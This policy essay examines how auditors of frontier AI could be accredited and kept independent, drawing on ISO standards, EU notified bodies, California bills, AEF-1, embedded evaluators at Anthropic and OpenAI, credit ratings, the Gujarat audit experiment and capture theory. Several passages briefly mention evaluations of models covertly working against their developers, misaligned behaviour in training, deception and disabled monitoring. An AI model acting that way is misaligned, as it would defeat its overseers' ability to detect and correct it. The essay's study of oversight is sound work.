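|---|---|---|
| A company's AI management system | Certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| A certifier of management systems | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17021-1, plus ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| A certifier of products, processes or services | Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| An accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies | ISO/IEC 17011 |

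ISO/IEC 17011 contains several protections that any AI accreditor could copy. The people who assess an applicant may not decide whether to accredit it. The accreditation body may not sell consultancy or offer the services it accredits others to provide. Its assessors watch certifiers at work and read their files. An accreditation cycle lasts at most five years, and the accreditor must examine some of the certifier's work at least every two years.

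The newest standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, including what their audit teams need to know. Kalkar and colleagues suggest drawing on it when approving AI auditors. It fills a gap, because a competent auditor of factory quality systems may know nothing about training data.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification from Schellman, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. The certificate is evidence that a company has an orderly process for managing AI, and the certifier's accreditation does not make it a finding about a model. A company could follow such a process carefully and still release a model that helps people make weapons, because its tests were poor or it accepted too much risk.

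Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 comes closer to addressing whether the product itself is safe, but it works best with a stable product and a detailed specification, and frontier AI has neither. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a model can respond differently to the same input, and that a system that passed last month may behave differently after an update. Evaluators often cannot see how a model reaches its answers, so their whole method depends on the access they get. An accreditor that checks only whether a certifier followed its procedure could miss that the procedure could never have found the problem.

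### How the European Union designates a notified body

EU law provides for these accreditors. A notified body is an organization that a member state has authorized to assess products before they go on the market, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 extends this arrangement to some high-risk AI systems. Every member state must have at least one notifying authority to run the authorization process. The state may leave the assessment and monitoring of candidates to its national accreditation body.

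A candidate applies to the authority in the country where it is established. It lists the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system it is competent to assess, and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one. Without a certificate, it must supply other documents showing that it meets the Act's requirements. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the candidate is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the candidate may begin work, and its certificates count throughout the EU.

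The national authority must then monitor the body, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate, and if it finds that a body no longer qualifies and the member state fails to act, it can withdraw the designation itself. This is a useful check on a national authority that is reluctant to discipline a local firm.

The Act's independence rules cover both the assessor and the authority above it. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors, and others with an economic interest in the system. Its top managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that would conflict with their independence. The notifying authority may not offer assessments or commercial consultancy, and the officials who approve a candidate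 may not be the ones who assessed it.

The notified-body system has a narrow reach, covering some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. Companies assess most other high-risk systems themselves. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, so no notified body approves a frontier model as such. A company that needs a notified body can usually choose which one to hire.

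Designation also started slowly. The rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies took effect on 2 August 2025, but many member states missed that deadline for naming their authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards and national arrangements were not ready. It is therefore too early to tell whether the procedure selects good assessors of AI. Its record elsewhere is mixed. In medical devices, a notified body kept certifying a French manufacturer that was filling breast implants with unapproved silicone.

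### California's shortcut for accountants

California's AB 1405 relies on an existing profession more simply, by accepting accountants' own professional standards in place of most of its rules on independence and reporting. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the exemption applies to registered AI auditors who are licensed to practise public accountancy, so accountants still have to join the register.

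Accountants already have rules on conflicts, evidence and record-keeping, and a board that can end their careers. That is a good argument against giving them a second set of rules, which could contradict the first. But the existing rules were written for financial work. They can bar an accountant from owning shares in a client, but they don't help her judge whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was hard enough. The accountancy board's investigators would face the same problem with a complaint about an AI audit.

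Business groups cited the lack of comparable standards for AI in opposing AB 1405. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a site that covers government meetings, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors. Its representative said a register without them would encourage questionable audits and "breed distrust". At the same hearing, the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, argued that registered auditors could give the public confidence in AI systems, as audited financial statements do for businesses.

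The Chamber is right that a register alone cannot separate good auditors from bad ones, but that is a better argument for adding standards than for waiting. Accounting standards developed alongside the demand for audits, and the big changes of 2002 came after a scandal. If no public body oversees AI auditors until they have mature professional standards, they may have little reason to agree on those standards.

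### AEF-1 and who checks it

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of specialist evaluation organizations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. As Adan and colleagues describe it, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to work thoroughly, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results.

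AEF-1 also prohibits payment that depends on the findings and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer. People should take no part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family members directly hold shares in the company being evaluated. This is stricter than Brundage and colleagues' proposal, which bars only lead auditors from holding such shares, although several people worked on both documents.

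SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, helped to write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it complies. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, to measure what the model could do if someone bypassed them. It tells readers which versions it could test and whether limited access could have affected its judgement. Developers see its reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential information, but have no authority to hide unfavourable results. It accepts payment from some companies to cover its costs, and discloses whether it was paid.

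These are sensible practices, and publishing them lets outsiders hold SecureBio to them. But SecureBio is describing its own conduct and names no outside body that verifies it. For now, AEF-1 is mainly a public promise by evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay independent watchdogs to check whether assessments meet AEF-1, which would give the standard some force before any law did.

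An accreditor could make the standard a condition of approval, but would have to be careful about whom it penalized, because several of the conditions depend on the developer. If a company allows four days for a test that needs four weeks, even an honest evaluator cannot meet the standard. Disqualifying the evaluator would punish the wrong party and might even suit the developer. A better rule would require the evaluator to report the shortage of time and refuse to draw a conclusion that the evidence could not support. Kalkar and colleagues likewise say that insufficient evidence should be a valid result of an evaluation.

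### One target or several

A new board would be easier to watch than the ISO chain because everyone would know who had approved a bad auditor. It would also be easier to capture, since developers would know whose appointments, budget and staff to influence. Once captured, it could lower the standard for every auditor at once. The board would deal with few regulated firms and few developers, so its officials would meet the same people repeatedly. Its best protection is probably the evidence it would collect if it had to inspect completed audits and sometimes have another auditor repeat one. A later board or a court could then use that record to examine a lenient decision.

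The ISO chain spreads decisions across more organizations, but they check different things. The accreditor mostly examines the certifier, other accreditors examine the accreditor, and none of them necessarily looks closely at the developer. A weak test can therefore pass through several layers of review without anybody asking whether it measures danger.

Fees create another risk, because accreditation bodies commonly charge the organizations they accredit. An accreditor with 1,000 clients paying equal fees would lose 0.1% of its income by removing one AI auditor, while a specialist accreditor with only ten such clients would lose 10%. The general accreditor therefore has less financial reason to be lenient, although it is likely to know less about AI. A large certification group weakens that advantage if it buys accreditation for dozens of other services from the same body and can threaten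 to move them all.

Whether an auditor can carry out a threat to switch accreditors depends on the country. EU law gives each member state a single national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit or compete with its counterparts abroad. In the United States, several private accreditors compete, so an unhappy auditor can look for another. American lawmakers who wanted to use existing accreditors for AI audits could reduce this risk by choosing a single accreditor, or by requiring any auditor that switches to disclose its previous accreditor's findings.

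*Outsider Oversight* points to a stronger remedy from food safety. The US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor refuses to hand over its records or certified a supplier later linked to an outbreak of foodborne illness. With a similar power over AI auditors, a public body could act on a dangerous failure even when the private accreditor had found every procedure in order. To tell negligence from bad luck, the public body would need the auditor's records and the expertise to understand them.

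California's criteria for IVOs are due by May 2027, before any new board could be ready, so the state will have to decide how much to borrow from existing standards. ISO/IEC 42006 could help the Government Operations Agency judge an applicant's audit procedures, and AEF-1 could help it judge the conditions of a model evaluation. Neither standard would supply the inspectors the agency needs to check the IVOs' work afterwards.

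## The case that approval is not enough while developers choose and pay

An accreditor can check a licensed auditor's methods and files, but the developer still decides whether to hire or rehire the auditor, what to pay it and which systems to let it see. Critics of the licensing proposals argue that this gives even a competent auditor a reason to be lenient, and that approval cannot remove that reason because the pressure comes after the auditor is approved. CalMatters reported that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs".

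SB 813 and the Illinois Act both ban fees that depend on an audit's result. These bans protect the auditor during the current contract, but the developer can still hire a different auditor for the next one without explaining why.

Scholl argues that an auditor gains from leniency immediately, through repeat business, while the penalty for a bad audit comes years later and is often small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of just $745,000. Scholl also points out that under Fathom's version of licensing, a verifier's only serious sanction against a developer is to end the relationship and lose a client. Hadfield and Clark would let verifiers impose smaller penalties, which would help, but a developer could still leave a verifier that had fined it.

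### Credit ratings before 2008

Scholl's main precedent is the credit rating agencies. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. The US government recognized the main agencies, so they had something like an IVO's licence. If an analyst thought a security did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a competitor more willing to give that rating. An agency that refused to give undeserved ratings would have lost market share in a boom.

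*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examines 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are pools of debt divided into slices, with the safest slice repaid first. A leading rating agency used a model to calculate how much of each pool could be rated AAA, but its analysts often allowed more. They tended to add most where the model had allowed least. The pools with the largest additions later suffered the worst downgrades, so the analysts had probably not spotted strengths that the model missed. Griffin and Tang could not observe the analysts' motives, but one would expect this pattern if the analysts were working towards the ratings that issuers wanted.

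It is less clear whether more competition makes this worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied corporate bonds as a third agency, Fitch, won business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no such effect after allowing for differences between industries. The rating agencies are therefore good evidence that official recognition doesn't prevent inflated ratings, but weaker evidence that licensing more AI verifiers would lower standards.

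Supporters of private verification can reply that concern for their reputation keeps auditors honest. Arthur Andersen's clients left after Enron because an audit by a disgraced firm was worth little. Also, many AI evaluators are nonprofits whose staff joined because they worry about AI, and these organizations publish unwelcome findings.

But reputation works best when customers want a strict check. Someone buying a building does not want it to burn down, so she has reason to prefer a strict fire inspector. Scholl thinks that because much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people, some buyers of AI might see minimal compliance as a sign that the developer had focused on useful features. If so, a strict auditor's reputation would be worth less to a developer.

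Lawsuits could also discipline auditors, but plaintiffs cannot collect more than the auditor and its insurer can pay. An auditor with $20 million in assets and no insurance stands to lose the same $20 million whether its mistake leads to $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. The FRONTIER Act would also block most such suits against licensed verifiers.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best test of the critics' argument took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required many polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid an auditor the state had approved, much as a developer might choose an IVO.

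Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to try something different. They took 473 plants in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose 233 for a reformed system. The other 240 carried on as before. The reforms lasted two years and had four parts:

- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
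- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the technicians' measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

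Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the reformed plants. A lack of skill does not easily explain this difference, which suggests that stricter competence tests would not have solved the problem. If an accreditor had refused all of these auditors, their replacements would have faced the same incentives.

Pollution also fell at the reformed plants, by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. This improvement depended on a regulator that received the reports and could punish serious violations. An honest AI audit that no official acts on might change a developer's behaviour much less.

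The Gujarat experiment cannot show that assigning auditors works by itself, though supporters sometimes treat it as proof, because every reformed plant got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. The back-checks may have caused most of the improvement, since auditors who feared being caught might have reported honestly even to clients who had chosen them. Or the higher fee may have mattered most, because it paid for measurements that auditors had previously skipped. The bonus came later, but comparing the second year with the first does not isolate its effect, since the auditors and plants had also had a year to get used to the new system. To separate the effects, the experimenters would have needed groups of plants with some of the reforms and not others.

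The results probably carry over to AI in one respect, which is that approved auditors can mislead the public on a large scale when their clients choose and pay them. The remedy is harder to copy. A technician can measure the same chimney again with the same instrument and compare the result with a numerical legal limit. Another evaluator could similarly rerun a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, given the same version of the model and enough computing power. But a judgement that a company's safety culture is sound, or that its training did not encourage deception, cannot be checked against a single correct answer. An AI accreditor that wanted to pay a bonus for accuracy would have to begin with the repeatable tests and make sure that auditors did not neglect everything else.

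### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In AI, access may create more dependence than money does. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks, but the comparison is slightly too favorable because a bank does not choose its examiners.

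METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, but may not reveal what they cover (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms). Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR keeps the embedded team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

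These terms are good, and much better than the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. But a developer with a right to redact can still remove a great deal. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers learned METR's conclusion but could not check much of the reasoning behind it.

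Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. There is no sign that SecureBio will soften its findings as a result, but it would be better if the company under review did not decide whether to expand the reviewer's rights.

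OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four "embedded assessors". Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects the terms that OpenAI and the assessors published.

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, and restrictions on using what employees say |
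| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | A single training run at first |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings | Monitoring and debugging of training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

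OpenAI gives the assessors some of the material its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the task (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). It can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

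Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

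The restriction on publishing what employees say could matter more than the redactions. Apollo may not publish something it learned from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, OpenAI declined to confirm this, and the relevant logs were outside the agreed scope. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not tell readers about the monitoring system. Employees may also be reluctant to talk, because OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information with an outside collaborator.

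Repeat work is already part of these arrangements. OpenAI and METR have preliminarily agreed on a second, broader assessment but have not settled its scope. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with wider access. METR and Transluce may therefore have to negotiate with OpenAI while writing about it. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, recalled outside auditors bargaining with the company over small improvements in access and scope during his last week there. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined, a kind of tie that rules about audit fees would not have covered.

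None of this shows that an evaluator has hidden a finding, but the narrow scopes could mislead the public even if everyone is honest, because a developer can steer competent evaluators towards questions it expects to do well on. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, the main thing an Illinois auditor will have to examine. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety employees. If several groups saw the same evidence, each would find it harder to leave something out, but the company would still choose the groups.

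### Assignment and pooled funding

One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose and pay the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a similar arrangement for Europe, in which a fund run by an independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment.

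Pooling the money does little if the developer still chooses the auditor, because the auditor has to please the developer to be chosen again. Assigning auditors without pooling the money is better, but the developer can still argue over the bill or press for fewer hours, so the two belong together. The Federation's fee would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its first assigned auditor might leave unless membership brought a benefit it didn't want to lose.

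In Gujarat, an auditor mostly needed to reach a chimney or a drain, but an AI auditor needs internal documents, computing power and help from the developer's engineers. The law would also have to give assigned auditors a right to these things, or the developer could still reward friendly ones with better access.

Even with that right, an assigned auditor might get less candour than an invited one. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, which can make deeper changes harder to achieve. METR's employees at Anthropic can talk directly to colleagues there, while a state-appointed auditor may have to deal with the company's lawyers. This is a good reason to keep voluntary arrangements alongside compulsory audits, but a weak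 reason to let developers choose their compulsory auditors.

Scholl raises a different objection, that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. This is true of a simple lottery, where a verifier gets the same share of the work whatever it does and so gains nothing by inventing a better test. But a fund could give more work, or higher fees, to auditors whose findings held up when someone repeated their tests, as Gujarat did with its bonus. Auditors would then compete on accuracy, as judged by the fund, instead of convenience to the developer, at least on tests that can be repeated.

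Assigning auditors to developers gives developers a reason to capture whoever makes the assignments. At present, a developer looking for leniency has to find one lenient firm. Under assignment, it would have to influence the assigner, which is harder to do quietly but could get it lenient audits every year. A lottery helps because it leaves the assigner little to decide. If two of five approved auditors were lenient, a developer free to choose could have a lenient audit every year, but with a fresh random draw each year, its chance of three lenient audits in a row would be about 6%.

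A pure lottery is awkward in a field this small, though, because one auditor may be good at biological risk and another at cybersecurity, and some may already work for a competitor. But once the assigner matches auditors to audits, it has discretion again, and a developer can lobby for the auditor it prefers by claiming that nobody else has the expertise. The assigner could limit this by fixing the qualifications for each audit in advance and drawing at random from everyone who meets them. If only one auditor ever qualifies, it would at least be clear that assignment had become a formality.

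The Federation proposes a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors, but it also says that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies' independence and increased partisan influence over them. A clearinghouse under direct government oversight might therefore resist pressure from developers but give in to pressure from a president. Freedman hopes that independent verifiers would protect the facts about a model from politics. Scholl doubts that any testing arrangement can, citing the political fights over safe vaccines.

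### Mandatory insurance

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished from AI Frontiers, treats the developer's power to select and pay its verifier as a basic flaw in the IVO proposals. Its alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer's safety before agreeing to cover it.

An insurer has better incentives than a verifier, because it has to pay the claims if a model it covers proves dangerous, while a verifier that passes the same model keeps its fee. The insurer can also charge careful developers less, which rewards real improvements in safety. For fairly common harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers, insurers could learn from claims and adjust their prices within a few years.

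Rare catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose three insurers put the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss at 1 in 100, 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000. Ignoring other costs, they would have to charge $100 million, about $33 million and $10 million a year to break even. The developer would buy from the third, so competition would reward the most optimistic insurer. Even if the first insurer was right, there would be about a 90% chance of no such loss in the next ten years, and until one happened the third would look like the better judge.

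Like an auditor facing a lawsuit, an insurer cannot lose more than it has. One with $2 billion to pay claims would have little financial reason to care whether a catastrophe cost $2 billion or $10 billion. Lawmakers could require insurers to hold more capital, but fewer companies would then offer cover. If the government promised to pay the largest losses, more insurers might enter the market, but they would have less reason to prevent those losses.

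Insurers don't seem eager for the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they cannot price the risk properly because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed good ways to verify their customers' security. That article is mostly about businesses that use AI, and an insurer covering one of the few frontier developers could make much closer inspection a condition of cover. But to do that it would need its own auditors, and would have to hire them from the same small pool.

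### What California's advisers recommended

In November 2026, California published the recommendations that Newsom had asked for in September. The Government Operations Agency wrote the report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). One of the four was Gillian Hadfield, a leading supporter of private verification.

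The report would make SB 813's optional scheme compulsory. The state would set baseline standards, and licensed IVOs would turn them into test procedures and assess the largest developers continuously during a model's development and use. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or technical expertise. Using that power strictly could cause problems in a market with so few buyers.

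UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that IVOs would also have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would be a large change from the voluntary arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. The public might still see a heavily edited report, but if the state had staff able to understand the full version, they could compare it with the evidence and ask why a verifier had reached a mild conclusion.

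The report is more cautious about who picks the auditor, recommending only that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting developers hire their own. It also proposes a surcharge on the fees developers pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. The surcharge depends on developers continuing to pay auditors, and it would add more to the cost of a thorough audit than a cheap one. A levy based on a developer's revenue or computing power would not rise with the cost of the audit, and could pay for the audits themselves.

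The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and members can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. In the statement CalMatters quoted, he did not say who should choose the auditors.

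## How an approval process can be captured

Whoever approves AI auditors will control something that developers and auditors both want. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how often officials in that position end up serving the industries they oversee, and what evidence would prove that they do.

### Concentrated interests

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that costs each voter a few dollars a year is not worth a voter's effort to fight, but the few companies that gain from it will pay for lobbyists and campaigns. Stigler expected companies to ask for limits on new competitors more often than for cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. The US Civil Aeronautics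 Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airlines since it was created in 1938.

In Stigler's account of licensing, barbers meet no organized opposition when they ask for a licence requirement that keeps rivals out, because they serve the general public. An occupation that serves a few large employers does meet opposition, because the employers would pay the higher prices. In Stigler's figures for 1960, about 40% of people in licensed professions were employees, compared with nearly 90% in unlicensed ones. Frontier AI auditors have few customers, so on this theory developers should be able to resist a scheme that makes audits scarce and expensive. They would have less reason to resist a scheme that admits many lenient auditors.

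Stigler's general claim was stronger than his evidence. In ten of the eleven occupations he tested, an occupation's size and its concentration in cities explained less than a fifth of the variation in when states began licensing it. An anniversary essay in ProMarket admires his article but still faults him for overclaiming. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture".

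### Paying for silence

Stigler treated government more or less as a single seller of favours. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988, published 1991) separated the official who knows the facts from the legislature that relies on her. In its model, a regulated company knows whether its costs are high or low. An agency that reports to Congress sometimes finds proof of which they are and sometimes finds nothing. It cannot forge evidence, but it can hide proof by claiming to have found nothing. A low-cost company makes extra profit as long as Congress doesn't know its costs are low, so it will pay the agency to stay silent.

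Congress has two defences. It can reward the agency for bringing proof with more than the company would offer for its silence. It can also change the company's contract so that the agency's silence is worth less to the company, although this weakens the company's incentive to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole list inducements the company can offer other than money: later jobs, friendships, help for politicians who influence the agency, and refraining from public criticism.

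An accreditor is in the agency's position when it has evidence that an approved auditor did poor work. In the model, groups that want the truth to come out have less power than groups that gain from keeping Congress uninformed, and two of the latter can reinforce each other even when they want different things. A developer that wants a lenient audit and an auditor that skipped half its tests both gain if the accreditor doesn't investigate.

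An example with invented figures shows when a deal is possible. An official at an accreditor finds proof that an auditor passed a model without running the required tests. If she reports it, the developer will have to delay a product at a cost of $1 million, so the developer hints at a well-paid job. It has to disguise the favour, and she cannot be sure of getting it, so every $2 the developer spends is worth only $1 to her. The developer would spend at most $1 million to avoid the delay, which makes its best offer worth $500,000 to her. A deal is possible only if she would stay silent for that much or less.

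If somebody discovers the deal, she will lose $2 million in salary, pension and future work. With a 10% chance of discovery, her expected loss is $200,000, and both sides gain from the deal. At 30%, her expected loss is $600,000, which is more than the developer can offer. In general, the deal fails when

*pL* > *G*/*c*,

where *p* is the chance of discovery, *L* is the official's loss, *G* is the developer's gain from her silence, and *c* is what the developer must spend to give her $1 of value.

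Having a second auditor repeat some audits helps on both sides of this inequality. It raises the chance of discovery and lowers the developer's gain, because the first auditor's silence is worth little if the second will probably expose the problem anyway. If the gain fell to $300,000, the developer could offer only $150,000 of value, and even a 10% chance of discovery would prevent the deal.

### Capture without a deal

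A developer does not need to pay an official who already agrees with it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) discusses what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials who deal with an industry every week pick up its assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. *A Theory of Soft Capture* finds the evidence for bribery and revolving doors scarce and inconclusive, and instead models capture as working through control of information. For example, three developers might tell an AI accreditor that showing auditors their training records would endanger trade secrets. If the accreditor had no engineer who could judge whether this was true, it could write a weak rule in good faith.

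Capture can also work in two directions. Stigler worried about rules that block new competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. An AI accreditor could suffer from both at once.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people allege capture far too readily. They ask for three kinds of evidence:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute;
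- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A benefit to the industry is not enough to show capture, because a good rule or an honest mistake can also benefit it. In a review of the book, Wallach calls this definition exceptionally demanding, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. He notes that even the editors' best example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, does not clearly meet it.

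The standard is better suited to judging an accusation of capture than to designing an institution. A legislature can reasonably stop an accreditor's staff from negotiating jobs with developers without proof that anyone has done so. Carpenter and Moss also warn against abolishing a regulator at the first sign of capture. Weak capture, as they define it, reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than having no regulation. A partly captured accreditor might still keep out incompetent auditors, in which case repairing it would make more sense than abolishing it.

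### Writing the criteria

Accounting firms, established evaluators and developers can all gain from criteria that few others meet. Suppose an accreditor accepted only applicants that had completed three audits with deep access to frontier models. Developers would in effect have chosen the candidates by granting them access, even though the rule appears to test experience. A requirement to carry $100 million of insurance would favour large accounting firms over nonprofits, but it might still be a good rule because it would make the threat of a lawsuit more serious. Since the text of a rule rarely shows whether it was written to favour someone, an outsider can learn more by comparing successive drafts with the letters that interested parties sent, and by counting how many existing organizations would qualify under each version.

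California's legislative record shows how hard such traces are to interpret. In July 2026 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed changes to the commission that SB 813 would have created at that stage. The changes would have replaced the president of the state accountancy board, who regulates accountants, with a practising accountant who "represents the accounting and auditing profession" and has experience of AI assurance. The package also included an instruction for the commission to align its criteria with existing professional audit standards where practicable. The commission was later removed from the bill, but the instruction on standards became law. Accounting firms benefit from it, and the committee attributed the package to feedback from unnamed stakeholders. But shared standards also save auditors from duplicating work, so this is a reason to look at the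 letters but far from proof of capture.

The SEC's criteria for recognizing credit rating agencies protected incumbents. In 1975 the SEC let brokers hold less capital against bonds with good ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", a term it did not define. Its staff decided who qualified by sending no-action letters, saying they would not recommend enforcement against a broker that relied on a particular agency's ratings. They looked mainly at whether users of ratings across the country already accepted the agency. A newcomer could hardly win that acceptance when only its recognized competitors' ratings counted under the rule.

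The SEC's staff initially recognized Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and added four more agencies by 1992, but mergers had cut the number to three by the end of 2000. The staff then recognized Dominion Bond Rating Service in 2003 and A.M. Best in 2005. In 2006 Congress replaced recognition by staff letter with a registration system that had published requirements and a deadline for decisions. Ten agencies were registered by late 2008, but the original three still issued the great majority of ratings.

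The incumbents gained from the old system. But the SEC had a legitimate reason to ask about national acceptance: it wanted to stop brokers from relying on ratings bought from an unknown firm. There is also little evidence that the incumbents got the SEC to adopt the test for their own benefit. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a badly designed entry rule that the SEC was slow to fix, not a proven case of capture. An AI accreditor could make the same mistake by asking whether developers already accept an auditor's work.

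### Choosing who applies

Developers can promote lenient auditors without influencing anyone at the accreditor. They can give a favoured firm access to their models, paid projects and a warm reference, all of which a critic will lack, and the firm will then submit the strongest application. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) notes that scientists and civil society groups often depend on companies to grant access voluntarily. It also cites a concern, which it calls "audit capture", that online platforms could use their market power against outside auditors. It proposes a legal right of access to data and models that covers researchers, journalists and civil society groups.

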